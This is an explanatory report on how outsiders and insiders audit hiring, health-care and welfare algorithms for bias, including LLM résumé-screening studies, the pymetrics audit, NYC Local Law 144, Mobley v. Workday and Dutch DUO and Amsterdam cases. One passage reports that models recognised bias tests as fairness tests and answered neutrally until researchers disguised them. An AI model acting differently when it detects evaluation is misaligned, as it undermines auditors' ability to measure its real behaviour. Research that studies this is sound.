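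GPT-3.5 was also the only model that significantly favoured men. Most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Both tests found GPT-3.5 less favourable to Black names, so these results do not refute Bloomberg's. But the differences between models mean that testing one provides little information about its successors, and a vendor can replace the model inside a product without telling job seekers.

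Even the direction of the gap can depend on what the auditor asks the model to do. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, varying sex and ethnic group but not work history, education or skills. They asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary for each version. Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 1% to 2.8%, whether it was asked to act as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert.

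Besides changing names, titles and pronouns, the researchers gave the male résumés words such as "technical" and the female ones words such as "understanding". In a smaller experiment with 300 résumés, they varied these descriptions separately. Where names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the salary gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. An auditor who changed everything together would have wrongly attributed the whole gap to the applicant's apparent sex.

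Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models on hiring, lending and medical triage. In 40,726 requests, the models rated candidates singly, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction. In hiring, further rankings ruled out a penalty for Black names of more than about 0.05 places. By comparison, being listed first improved a candidate's position by 0.11 places.

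The researchers had to disguise the ranking test to get a useful answer. When they showed a model four identical applications with names from different racial groups, it always ranked them equal. When asked afterwards about the purpose of the request, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. The models also ranked applications equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties need not mean that they were hiding a preference. For the disguised version, the researchers spread the names across applications of varying quality and balanced them so that no group got the weaker applications more often. The models then said unprompted that the request was a fairness test in only 2% of cases.

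Other irrelevant features can influence a model too. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that evaluators prefer text from particular AI models regardless of the candidate's quality. An employer trying to choose the least biased model may get different answers from different audits. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten bias tests on ten models and found that the tests generally detected bias but ranked the models inconsistently.

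A model can also pass a paired test because it screens applicants poorly. A filter that gave every applicant 70 out of 100 would never treat two names differently. Webster tested eight widely used AI platforms for racial and gender bias, then tested their competence with résumés that did not suit the role and résumés padded with keywords. Several platforms that had looked relatively unbiased could not tell relevant from irrelevant experience. An auditor with only query access can check for this by including some applications that are clearly better than others.

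### From the model to the employer's decision

What a vendor adds to a base model can remove a bias or create one. Deleting names before the model reads a résumé removes the name effects that Gao and colleagues measured, although other cues may remain. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic hiring details. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. A test of a base model therefore gives a reason to examine the products built on it, but does not establish how any of them behaves.

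Testing the product itself still leaves out the employer's threshold, which can make the same change in score harmless or serious. Suppose a filter's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and a certain kind of name lowers an applicant's score by 2 points.

| Employer's cut-off | Selected without the penalty | Selected with the penalty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
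| 50 | 84% | 79% | 0.94 |
| 73 | 9.7% | 6.7% | 0.69 |

The first employer would comfortably meet the four-fifths rule of thumb and the second would fail it, although both use the same software. An auditor with query access could measure the 2-point penalty but would not know which row applied. An employer may also change the threshold for each vacancy or ignore the score when a recruiter likes a candidate.

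Invented applications also reveal little about how a filter affects the people who really apply. A filter could pass every name test and still reject far more women because it penalises career gaps, just as the invented welfare office could flag more immigrants through their postcodes. New York City's required bias audits address this by comparing selection rates among real applicants where the data exist. Test applications cannot show whether people with high scores do the job better, because invented applicants cannot be hired. Even several thousand queries can miss a fault that only rare inputs trigger.

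### Accounts, contracts and custom settings

Query access to a commercial product can also be hard to get. Rhea and colleagues paid $2,250 for nine months of Humantic AI and $753.82 for Crystal. A university can afford that, but many vendors sell only to employers after a sales call and can turn an auditor away.

A vendor may also notice the test. Humantic AI worked out within a week that its new customers were auditors and offered to collaborate. The researchers declined because they wanted to stay independent, and so gave up possible access to the company's data, features and model parameters. They had no reason to think the company changed its system in response, but they could not rule it out. An auditor using an ordinary customer's account cannot confirm that other customers get the same model.

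Contracts are a further obstacle, since a vendor's terms of service may forbid customers to enter false applicants or probe how the product works. Academics who wanted to test job websites with invented profiles brought *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), in which a US federal court concluded that breaking a consumer website's terms is not in itself a crime under the federal computer fraud law. The company can still close the account or sue for breach of contract.

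The hardest barrier for an outside auditor is that many employers customise the product. Crystal compares candidates with a "benchmark candidate" or a job description, and Humantic AI lets an employer name an existing employee as the ideal. Rhea and colleagues did not test the match scores because they did not know how real employers defined an ideal candidate. MIT Technology Review's reporters obtained match scores, but only for an ideal they had chosen themselves. To test the filter that a particular company applies to its own applicants, an auditor needs that company's settings, usually from the employer or the vendor.

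## What did hiring audits find when the vendor or employer supplied the material?

In 2020 the American hiring company pymetrics let four researchers from Northeastern University read its source code and the working files from seven client projects. Someone testing the product through an ordinary customer account could not have seen either.

Pymetrics sold employers a screening test made of twelve short computer games adapted from psychological studies. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how the company built a separate model for each client and job. Typically, 50 to 100 of the client's high-performing employees played the games, and the model learned to distinguish their play from that of other people in pymetrics' database. Applicants then played the same games, and the company usually recommended those who scored in the top half.

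### The four-fifths rule

Pymetrics promised that every model it released would satisfy the four-fifths rule, which US agencies set out in 1978 as a rough test for discrimination in hiring. The rule compares the selection rates of the least and most selected groups:

impact ratio = lowest selection rate / highest selection rate ≥ 0.8

Suppose a model recommends 90 of 300 white applicants (30%), 50 of 200 Asian applicants (25%) and 22 of 100 Black applicants (22%). The impact ratio is 22/30, or 0.73, so the model fails. If it had recommended two more Black applicants, the ratio would have been 24/30, or 0.80, and the model would have passed. Neither result proves whether unlawful discrimination occurred.

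Before releasing a model, pymetrics calculated this ratio on a "bias group", usually more than 10,000 past players who had stated their sex and race. The auditors examined whether the company did this and whether anyone could get around it.

### A paid audit with an agreed scope

Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university before the researchers delivered their findings. The contract let them publish unfavourable results, but not the company's code, data or internal manuals. They had to give pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem before disclosing it. They published the contract, the non-disclosure agreement and the budget.

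The two sides agreed on the scope in advance, and the researchers chose five questions within it. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, their audit report, says they did not tell the company beforehand what the questions were or how they would investigate them.

The researchers received internal documents, the code modules, and eight notebooks (files that combine code with its results). One notebook was a blank template, and the other seven came from completed client projects. Only one of the seven came with its full data, including players' sex and race. They did all their analysis on a virtual machine that pymetrics provided, which addressed the company's concern about leaks.

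| Question | Answer | Main material used |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule as promised? | Yes, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups | Source code and documents |
| Do the models use sex or race as an input? | No, and they use no obvious substitute such as a postcode | Source code and training data |
| Could a client get a biased model past the test by supplying skewed data? | The researchers tried and failed | Source code, run on manipulated data |
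| Could an employee release a biased model? | The software would not prevent it, but a colleague had to review each model | Source code and the review procedure |
| Does the way the company fills in missing data undermine the test? | Not in the project they examined | One client's complete data |

The researchers could have answered some of these questions with less access than they had. A list of the model's 64 inputs would have mostly answered the second question. Pymetrics had already published its code for measuring unequal selection, so anyone could check the formula. But confirming that the model-building process always led to the test required the private code.

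The fourth answer would have been the hardest to get from outside. A data scientist at pymetrics could upload a model without running the bias check, and the company's servers would not run it either. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. Someone who queried the finished models might have found that they all passed the bias check, but could not have learned how easily a failing model might get through.

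The last question required individual records. When a player skipped a game, the software filled the gap with the median value for all players. Wilson and colleagues found that some groups had more gaps than others and that groups often played differently, so the median might misrepresent some groups. They filled the gaps using other methods and retested the client's model, which still satisfied the rule at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile. Pymetrics could have run these tests and returned the results (remote execution), but it would have learned what the auditors were looking for.

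The researchers concluded pymetrics had passed. They assumed the files were genuine, and the company itself had drawn the sample of projects. A live demonstration, in which an employee built and released a model, gave them some reassurance. They drew no conclusion about projects where a client had asked for a different bias test, although one of the seven notebooks came from such a project.

### What the scope left out

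The researchers had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule and not to test combinations of sex and race. Leaving out those combinations could hide a large disparity. In this invented example, a model assesses 100 people in each of four groups.

| | White | Black | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men recommended | 60 | 40 | 50% |
| Women recommended | 40 | 60 | 50% |
| Overall | 50% | 50% | 50% |

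The impact ratio is 1.00 for sex and 1.00 for race, but across the four combinations of sex and race it is 40/60, or 0.67. An audit limited to the first two ratios would pass this model even if the auditors had all the code and records.

According to Wilson and colleagues, pymetrics was interested in examining combinations, but US regulators did not recognise them, and choosing a less accurate model to meet an unofficial standard might have led to a legal dispute. The legal risk could justify leaving the models unchanged, but it is a weaker reason not to measure the disparity.

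The audit also did not examine whether the games predict job performance. A program that recommended applicants at random would satisfy the four-fifths rule in the long run but give an employer no useful information about them. Pymetrics did set a minimum level of predictive performance for its models, and it gave the researchers a confidential presentation on validation studies of the games. The researchers urged the company to publish those results. As computer scientists, they did not think they were qualified to evaluate the games. That is a fair reason not to try, but an employer who reads that pymetrics passed an audit still would not know whether the product works.

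The audit also did not cover what happened to real applicants. Pymetrics says it retests its models each year on the people who applied, but the audit excluded those tests. The bias group consisted of past players, who might differ from the applicants for a particular job. To address this, pymetrics supplied summary figures showing players in 191 countries and models for jobs in 16 of 23 major occupational groups. These figures suggest variety but cannot establish that the group resembled any one employer's applicants. A spreadsheet listing real applicants' sex, race and whether the model recommended them would have tested the company's promise for those applicants more directly than the source code did.

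Critics of audits that companies commission worry that a company will use a favourable audit to improve its image, known as "audit washing", and that auditors will become too close to the industry. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites both concerns in its review of hiring audits. The pymetrics audit is open to both concerns, because the company planned to give the audit report to its clients and four of the academic paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics.

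Wilson and colleagues reply that those four contributed to the paper's background, design and discussion but did not alter the audit's methods or results. They also argue that if people trusted only unpaid audits, academics and journalists without other funding could not afford to do them. They think the audit succeeded largely because pymetrics had already documented practices that an outsider could test objectively.

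The payment terms answer the charge that pymetrics bought a favourable result, but a company that expects to fail can choose not to invite auditors. The audit established something narrow that no outsider could have confirmed: the standard process included the promised test, and the researchers could not trick it.

### Local Law 144 in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires much simpler evidence. An employer that uses certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool every year and must publish a summary. The auditor reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and combinations of the two. The auditor can calculate these from counts of applicants and selections, without access to the code or the model.

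The law does not set a minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other discrimination laws still apply. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by practitioners who carry out such audits, treats calculating impact ratios as the legal minimum and argues that mathematical measures alone cannot capture the effects of bias.

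For tools that give scores, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median. This can hide the effect of an employer's real cut-off. In the earlier example of a filter that deducts 2 points for certain names, the ratio was 0.69 at an employer's cut-off of 73. If half the applicants have such names, the ratio at the median is 0.85. The auditor would need to know the cut-off to notice the difference.

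An auditor may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result, the auditor can create test data. Cen and Alur point out that this requires at least query access.

### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checks and a follow-up survey, the researchers counted 18 employers with audit reports and 13 with notices telling applicants about the tools.

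The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. Of the 26 that replied to the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider cannot tell an employer with no such tool from one hiding a bad audit, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

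Some employers seem to withhold audits. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the audit. Employers have a reason to do so, since plaintiffs could use a low ratio in a discrimination lawsuit that would cost far more than the city's fines of $500 to $1,500 a day. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule. Yet people in the auditing industry told the same researchers that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fail that rule.

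Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 reports published up to early November 2024, containing 116 audits. In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Each audit contains many ratios, so this figure conflicts with the earlier one less than it seems to.

The audits found serious problems with the data. About 16% of the reports used test data. In one case, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the scores had no connection to the tool. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing.

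To see how much the missing data could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assumed in turn that every applicant with missing data belonged to one group. If a group has a known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and another x applicants have missing data, the group's selection rate lies in this range:

s/(a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(a + x)

Suppose a tool selected 25% of white applicants and 110 of 500 Black applicants (22%), which gives a ratio of 0.88. Another 200 applicants did not state their race. If all 200 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the ratio would be 0.63. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.77. When missing applicants are assigned this way, 70% of the published ratios could fall below 0.8. The authors acknowledge that this extreme case is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share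 was 28%.

Employers could narrow the range using their own records, which show how many of the applicants with missing data the tool selected. If it selected 44 of the 200, the ratio would lie between 0.67 and 1.13. Access to the model would not help, because it would not reveal the race of applicants who did not state it.

The city has done little to find violations. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) cites a December 2025 audit of the law's enforcement by the New York State Comptroller. The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17. Wright and colleagues explain that enforcement depends on complaints and that the law gives the agency no power to investigate proactively. Job seekers are unlikely to complain about a tool if they do not know an employer is using it.

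### What Mobley v. Workday has opened so far

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over material it would not give an auditor voluntarily. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and that every application failed. The news outlet Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* that the judge rejected the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed a claim that the tools have unequal effects. Workday denies wrongdoing.

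To measure unequal effects, the plaintiffs need to know which applicants the tools scored, what happened to those applicants, and their age, race and disability status. By late 2026 the court had given the plaintiffs only part of this information.

| Material | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| List of Workday's customers | Plaintiffs received it in October 2025 |
| Data, code and results from Workday's bias tests | Workday may withhold them |
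| Customers' records of applicants | Workday need not produce them |
| Workday's government filings on its own workforce | The court ordered Workday to produce them |

The last three rows come from an order of 29 May 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the bias tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The judge ruled that mentioning the testing in a public fact sheet did not oblige Workday to disclose the tests. Pymetrics, which had also advertised its testing, invited researchers to check it. Maatman and colleagues now advise companies to put lawyers in charge of their bias tests to keep the results privileged, which would leave future plaintiffs with less to examine.

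Favro's *AI Governance* describes contracts that require Workday to keep customers' data confidential and let customers seek a court order against disclosure. The judge concluded that Workday had no legal right to obtain the applicant records on demand, so the plaintiffs must ask employers individually. Some employers they approached told them to ask Workday.

The plaintiffs' lawyers were also slow to use the material they had. In an order of 14 January 2026, the Northern District of California criticised them for sending no third-party subpoenas in the three months since they received the customer list. They appeared not to have downloaded entire volumes of Workday's documents for several months.

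Workday now uses the missing records in its defence. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim, and on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to stop them from suing as a group. The court has not yet ruled. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that for most of these people there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs had obtained did not include it, and would not give an opinion on what caused the rejections.

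The news site PYMNTS, summarising an article by lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright, reports that Workday had to produce the historical data behind its bias audits. If Workday collected those data for Local Law 144, they may cover only race and sex, since that law does not require an analysis of age.

Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because most applicants would expect rejection with or without AI screening. By the plaintiffs' figures, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, or one for every 13 applications. A useful comparison would show whether older applicants fared worse, relative to younger ones, at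 employers that had switched on the features than at those that had not. That requires applicants' ages and outcomes from both groups of employers, but not Workday's source code. The court will hear the arguments over group claims on 9 March 2027.

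## Which findings needed internal data rather than the model?

Like the plaintiffs suing Workday, auditors of a US health-care score and of Dutch student-grant checks needed facts that a model doesn't contain. The health-care auditors needed a better measure of illness than the developer had used, and the Dutch auditors needed to know which students had a migration background.

### A score for extra medical care

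Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) cites industry estimates that such tools cover about 200 million people a year.

The study examined one widely used score at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3%. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

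The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The researchers had each patient's yearly scores, the insurance claims used to calculate them, later costs and the medical record, including laboratory results. The hospital also held patients' self-reported race. The researchers had no contact with the developer until they had finished, and no confidentiality agreement limited what they could publish.

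### Equal scores, unequal health

The researchers first compared patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension and anaemia among Black patients at any given score.

To see how this affected who got into the programme, they simulated a fairer selection, replacing white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual conditions, which a real score has to predict, so a new model would probably change the share by less.

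The score was nevertheless good at what the developer had trained it to do, which was to predict the next year's medical costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. With E for the average, as before, the two results are:

- E[cost | score, Black] ≈ E[cost | score, white]
- E[conditions | score, Black] > E[conditions | score, white]

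Both can be true because the health system spent, on average, $1,801 less a year per Black patient than per White patient with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, including transport, work and childcare, and to distrust and discrimination in medical care.

In a hypothetical example, each chronic condition leads to $2,500 of spending on a white patient and $2,000 on a Black patient. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five would each have $10,000 of spending, so a score that predicted spending correctly would rate them the same even though the Black patient is sicker. More accurate predictions would not correct this, because the problem is using spending as the label.

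The researchers tested this explanation by training three models on the hospital's data. All three left out race and differed only in their label. The table describes the top 3% of patients under each model.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
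| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Replacing cost with chronic conditions as the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. None of these models was a copy of the commercial one, but they can be compared fairly with each other because they differed only in the label.

Doctors' judgement did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been drawn at random from each score level at the same enrolment rates.

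### Were the weights needed?

| Finding | Material it rested on |
|---|---|
| Black patients were sicker at the same score | Recorded scores, race and medical records |
| Costs were similar at the same score | Recorded scores, race and insurance claims |
| The developer had used cost as the label | A description of the model |
| A different label would select different patients | Individual inputs, costs and medical records |

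None of these findings required the model's weights. A table of the average number of conditions and average costs, by race and score, would have been enough for the findings in the first two rows. The label was not secret, since the Society of Actuaries had already evaluated ten widely used tools, including this one, on how well they predicted costs.

Only the finding in the last row required individual records, because the researchers had to train new models. Even there, a smaller sample might have been enough to choose between labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that its method could identify the least biased of the same three labels from 1,024 patients' records.

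An auditor with the weights but no medical records would probably have missed the problem. Race was not an input, so the copy-and-change test from Rotterdam would have shown no effect. Comparing the predictions with the label would have shown that they were accurate for both groups.

Medical records are an imperfect measure of health too, because a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. If Black patients had more trouble getting care, the records probably understated how ill they were, and the real gap was larger than the measured one.

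The researchers needed the developer's help to find out whether the problem went beyond one hospital. When they shared their results, the developer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then tried a label that combined health and cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

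### Student grants in the Netherlands

The Dutch student-grant agency, DUO, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. Between 2012 and 2023 it looked for students who claimed the larger grant while living with their parents.

1. A formula gave each student between 0 and 180 points, based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents scored higher.
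2. DUO staff went through the list with written instructions and chose whom to investigate.
3. An outside firm visited the address or questioned the neighbours.
4. DUO decided whether the student had broken the rules, and could reclaim money and impose a fine.

Erasmus Magazine's *DUO fraud investigators mostly catch students with migration background* (2023) reports nearly 25,000 home visits since 2012 and almost 10,000 findings of abuse. DUO had reclaimed €13.2 million and imposed €7.4 million in fines.

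The formula was simple enough to work out by hand and did not use a student's origin. DUO did not record origin either, so even complete access to its files would not have shown how the checks affected students with a migration background.

### From court cases to linked records

In 2023 journalists from the Higher Education Press Agency, the investigative platform Investico and the broadcaster NOS approached 70 lawyers who had defended students, and 32 shared information covering 376 court cases, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023). DUO had lost one case in four. The education minister's letter to parliament, *Brief over de disproportionele vertegenwoordiging van studenten met een migratieachtergrond* (Rijksoverheid, 2023), repeats the journalists' main finding that 97% of the students in court had a migration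 background.

This figure is weak evidence about how DUO selected students. It depends on which lawyers replied and which students went to court, and it leaves out everyone DUO never visited. But it was enough for the minister to stop the selection process immediately, and DUO switched to random checks.

The ministry then commissioned the consulting firm PwC, which used migration statistics for each postcode. PwC found it plausible that DUO had checked students in neighbourhoods with many residents of migrant background more often than their scores implied. However, neighbourhood averages don't show which students there received a visit.

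DUO also hired Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit. In their first report, its auditors found that staff picked students living near their parents more often than the scores justified, but would not draw conclusions about discrimination without data on origin. On 1 March 2024, after both investigations, the minister and DUO's director-general apologised for indirect discrimination, meaning that an apparently neutral procedure had put a protected group at a disadvantage.

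Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) provided more precise figures two months later. DUO had sent its files to Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, which added students' and parents' countries of birth and returned totals for groups of students. The addendum used these totals to follow the students through each stage of the process. The next table converts the addendum's percentages for 2014 into approximate counts. A non-European background means that the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe.

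| Stage | Non-European background | All other students | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 54,700 | 193,950 | |
| Scored as high risk | 15,410 (28%) | 27,390 (14%) | 2.0 |
| Picked for a home visit | 1,780 (3.2%) | 1,030 (0.53%) | 6.1 |
| Visited, no abuse found | 710 (1.3%) | 860 (0.44%) | 3.0 |
| Visited, abuse found | 1,070 (2.0%) | 170 (0.09%) | 22 |

Algorithm Audit's own ratios for the middle three rows are 2.0, 6.2 and 3.0, and they compare the first group with students of Dutch origin only. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) points out that earlier evidence had relied on surnames and estimates.

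The journalists' figure for students who challenged DUO's decisions was roughly right. Between 79% and 85% of students who lodged an objection had a non-European background, depending on the year.

### What the formula could not explain

The formula accounted for part of the disparity. In the lowest levels of vocational education, 63.3% of grant recipients had a non-European background, compared with 13.2% at universities. The share was 42.1% among students living within a kilometre of their parents and 11.1% among those living more than 50 kilometres away. Age reduced the disparity, because students with a non-European background tended to be older and so received fewer points for age.

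But staff selection added more to the disparity than the formula did. Even among students with high-risk scores, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be picked as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. The written instructions may have produced this gap, for example by excluding student housing from visits, but the audit did not investigate the cause.

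An audit of the formula alone could have been misleading for 2019. That year, students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to receive a high-risk score, but 3.6 times as likely to be picked for a visit. Their rate of high-risk scores was lower partly because DUO more often had no address for their parents and so put these students in an "unknown" category.

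Algorithm Audit concluded that DUO's data could not show which group of students broke the rules more often. In 2014 investigators reported abuse in about 60% of visits to students with a non-European background, compared with about one in six visits to other students. DUO could have cited these results in its defence, but the selection process had already distorted who was visited, and DUO's random samples were too small to compare students by origin.

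The findings of abuse may also have been wrong. Erasmus Magazine describes a student, Amir, who lived with his aunt and uncle. Investigators visited six times, always between nine and five, and found nobody at home. Two neighbours then said that a couple and their young son lived there, and DUO treated this as proof that Amir did not live there. If such mistakes were more common in some communities, adding students' origins to the file would not correct them. The auditors needed reliable outcomes from a larger random sample, as with the missing Rotterdam labels.

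The random samples were still useful for testing the formula. According to the education ministry's letter to parliament, *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*, age and type of education did not predict abuse well enough to justify using them. Distance predicted abuse to some extent, but only at certain distances and only in higher education. EU law allows indirect discrimination if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim, so these results weakened any legal defence of the formula.

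### Repaying the students

In October 2024 a court in Overijssel ruled that DUO could not use evidence from a home visit in one student's case, because a discriminatory selection process had led to the visit. The minister expected other courts to agree and announced the next month that DUO would reverse every fine and repayment demand resulting from this process between 2012 and June 2023. The ministry expected to pay about 10,000 students. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the plan at €61 million.

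The minister acknowledged that some of the money would go to students who had deliberately cheated. DUO had no other evidence to distinguish them from the rest and could no longer collect any.

The apology came before the linked data, so the government did not need the data to admit discrimination. But the data gave it a much better measure of the disparity and showed that changing the formula would not be enough.

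### Looking for bias without the attribute

Holstege and colleagues also tested whether auditors could have detected the problem without data on origin. Their program starts with all the students in one group and keeps splitting whichever group has the most mixed risk labels. It divided 214,599 students from 2014 into three groups, in which 50%, 19% and 3% of students had high-risk scores. The statistics office's totals suggested that 41%, 17% and 10% of these groups, respectively, had a non-European background.

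The program was almost bound to find groups with different scores, because it grouped students by education, age and distance, the same three facts that determined their scores. The connection with migration came from the statistics office. Holstege and colleagues therefore present the method as a starting point for human experts and say that it cannot establish discrimination on its own.

### The privacy objection

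DUO could have filled the gap most simply by asking every student about their origin, but that would have created a sensitive file on hundreds of thousands of people, which DUO could leak or use to select students for checks. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts collecting data on ethnicity, religion and health for reasons like these. The EU AI Act allows an exception where such data are "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, though Holstege and colleagues think it is unclear how the two laws fit together.

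The Dutch audit avoided much of this risk because the statistics office already had data on students' origins. In this form of remote execution, DUO did not need to learn any student's origin, and the auditors received only totals, rounded to the nearest ten, with groups of fewer than ten people left out.

The arrangement limited what the auditors could check. They had to specify the 1,401 groups they wanted in advance and could not examine individual combinations of origin, score and outcome afterwards. Algorithm Audit could not guarantee that the data and queries at DUO and the statistics office were free of errors. It also could not study students whose grandparents had migrated, because the statistics office does not record them as a separate group.

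Records can be linked this way only where a trusted organisation already holds the protected attribute and can match it to the right people. The Netherlands had such an organisation, so DUO could probably have requested similar tables years before the journalists began calling lawyers.

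## Can outsiders test a system when its owner keeps the data or the code?

The auditors of the Dutch student grants never saw individual students' records, because Statistics Netherlands did the counting. When Lighthouse Reports examined a welfare model in Amsterdam with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, there was no such third party. The city ran the reporters' tests on its residents' data and sent back the totals.

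### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers already made that choice, and the city hoped a model would help it investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of their applications. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, but not sex, nationality or age.

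Lighthouse requested the code and documents in early 2023. The city was confident that it had built a fair system and released them at once, along with several versions of the model. The reporters could use this material to score an invented applicant, but could not tell how often the model was wrong about real ones. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records. The reporters had seen such records in Rotterdam only because of an accidental disclosure.

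Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes a form of remote execution. The reporters sent code to city officials, who ran it on the real data and returned the counts of true and false positives and negatives for each group. The tables split applicants into two groups in eight different ways (by sex, three age limits, Dutch citizenship, Western citizenship, and full-time and part-time parenthood). They covered three datasets and the model before and after a correction for bias. If the city filled in every combination, it sent 8 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 384 numbers.

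### What the tables showed

Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

The city chose to equalise the second row, because it wanted every group to carry the same burden of mistaken investigations. That measure depends on how many people in a group have nothing wrong with their application. With p for the share of applications that deserve investigation,

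share wrongly flagged = (1 − p) × false positive rate

Dividing the second row by the third gives 1 − p, which is 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch share to 13.7%, the false positive rate would still have been higher for non-Dutch applicants (34%) than for Dutch applicants (26%), so an honest non-Dutch applicant would have remained more likely to face an investigation. The values of p depend on caseworkers' judgement of what deserved investigation, which the city admitted was subjective.

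The city then tried the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which few organisations do before introducing a model. Those mistakes tended to affect the opposite groups.

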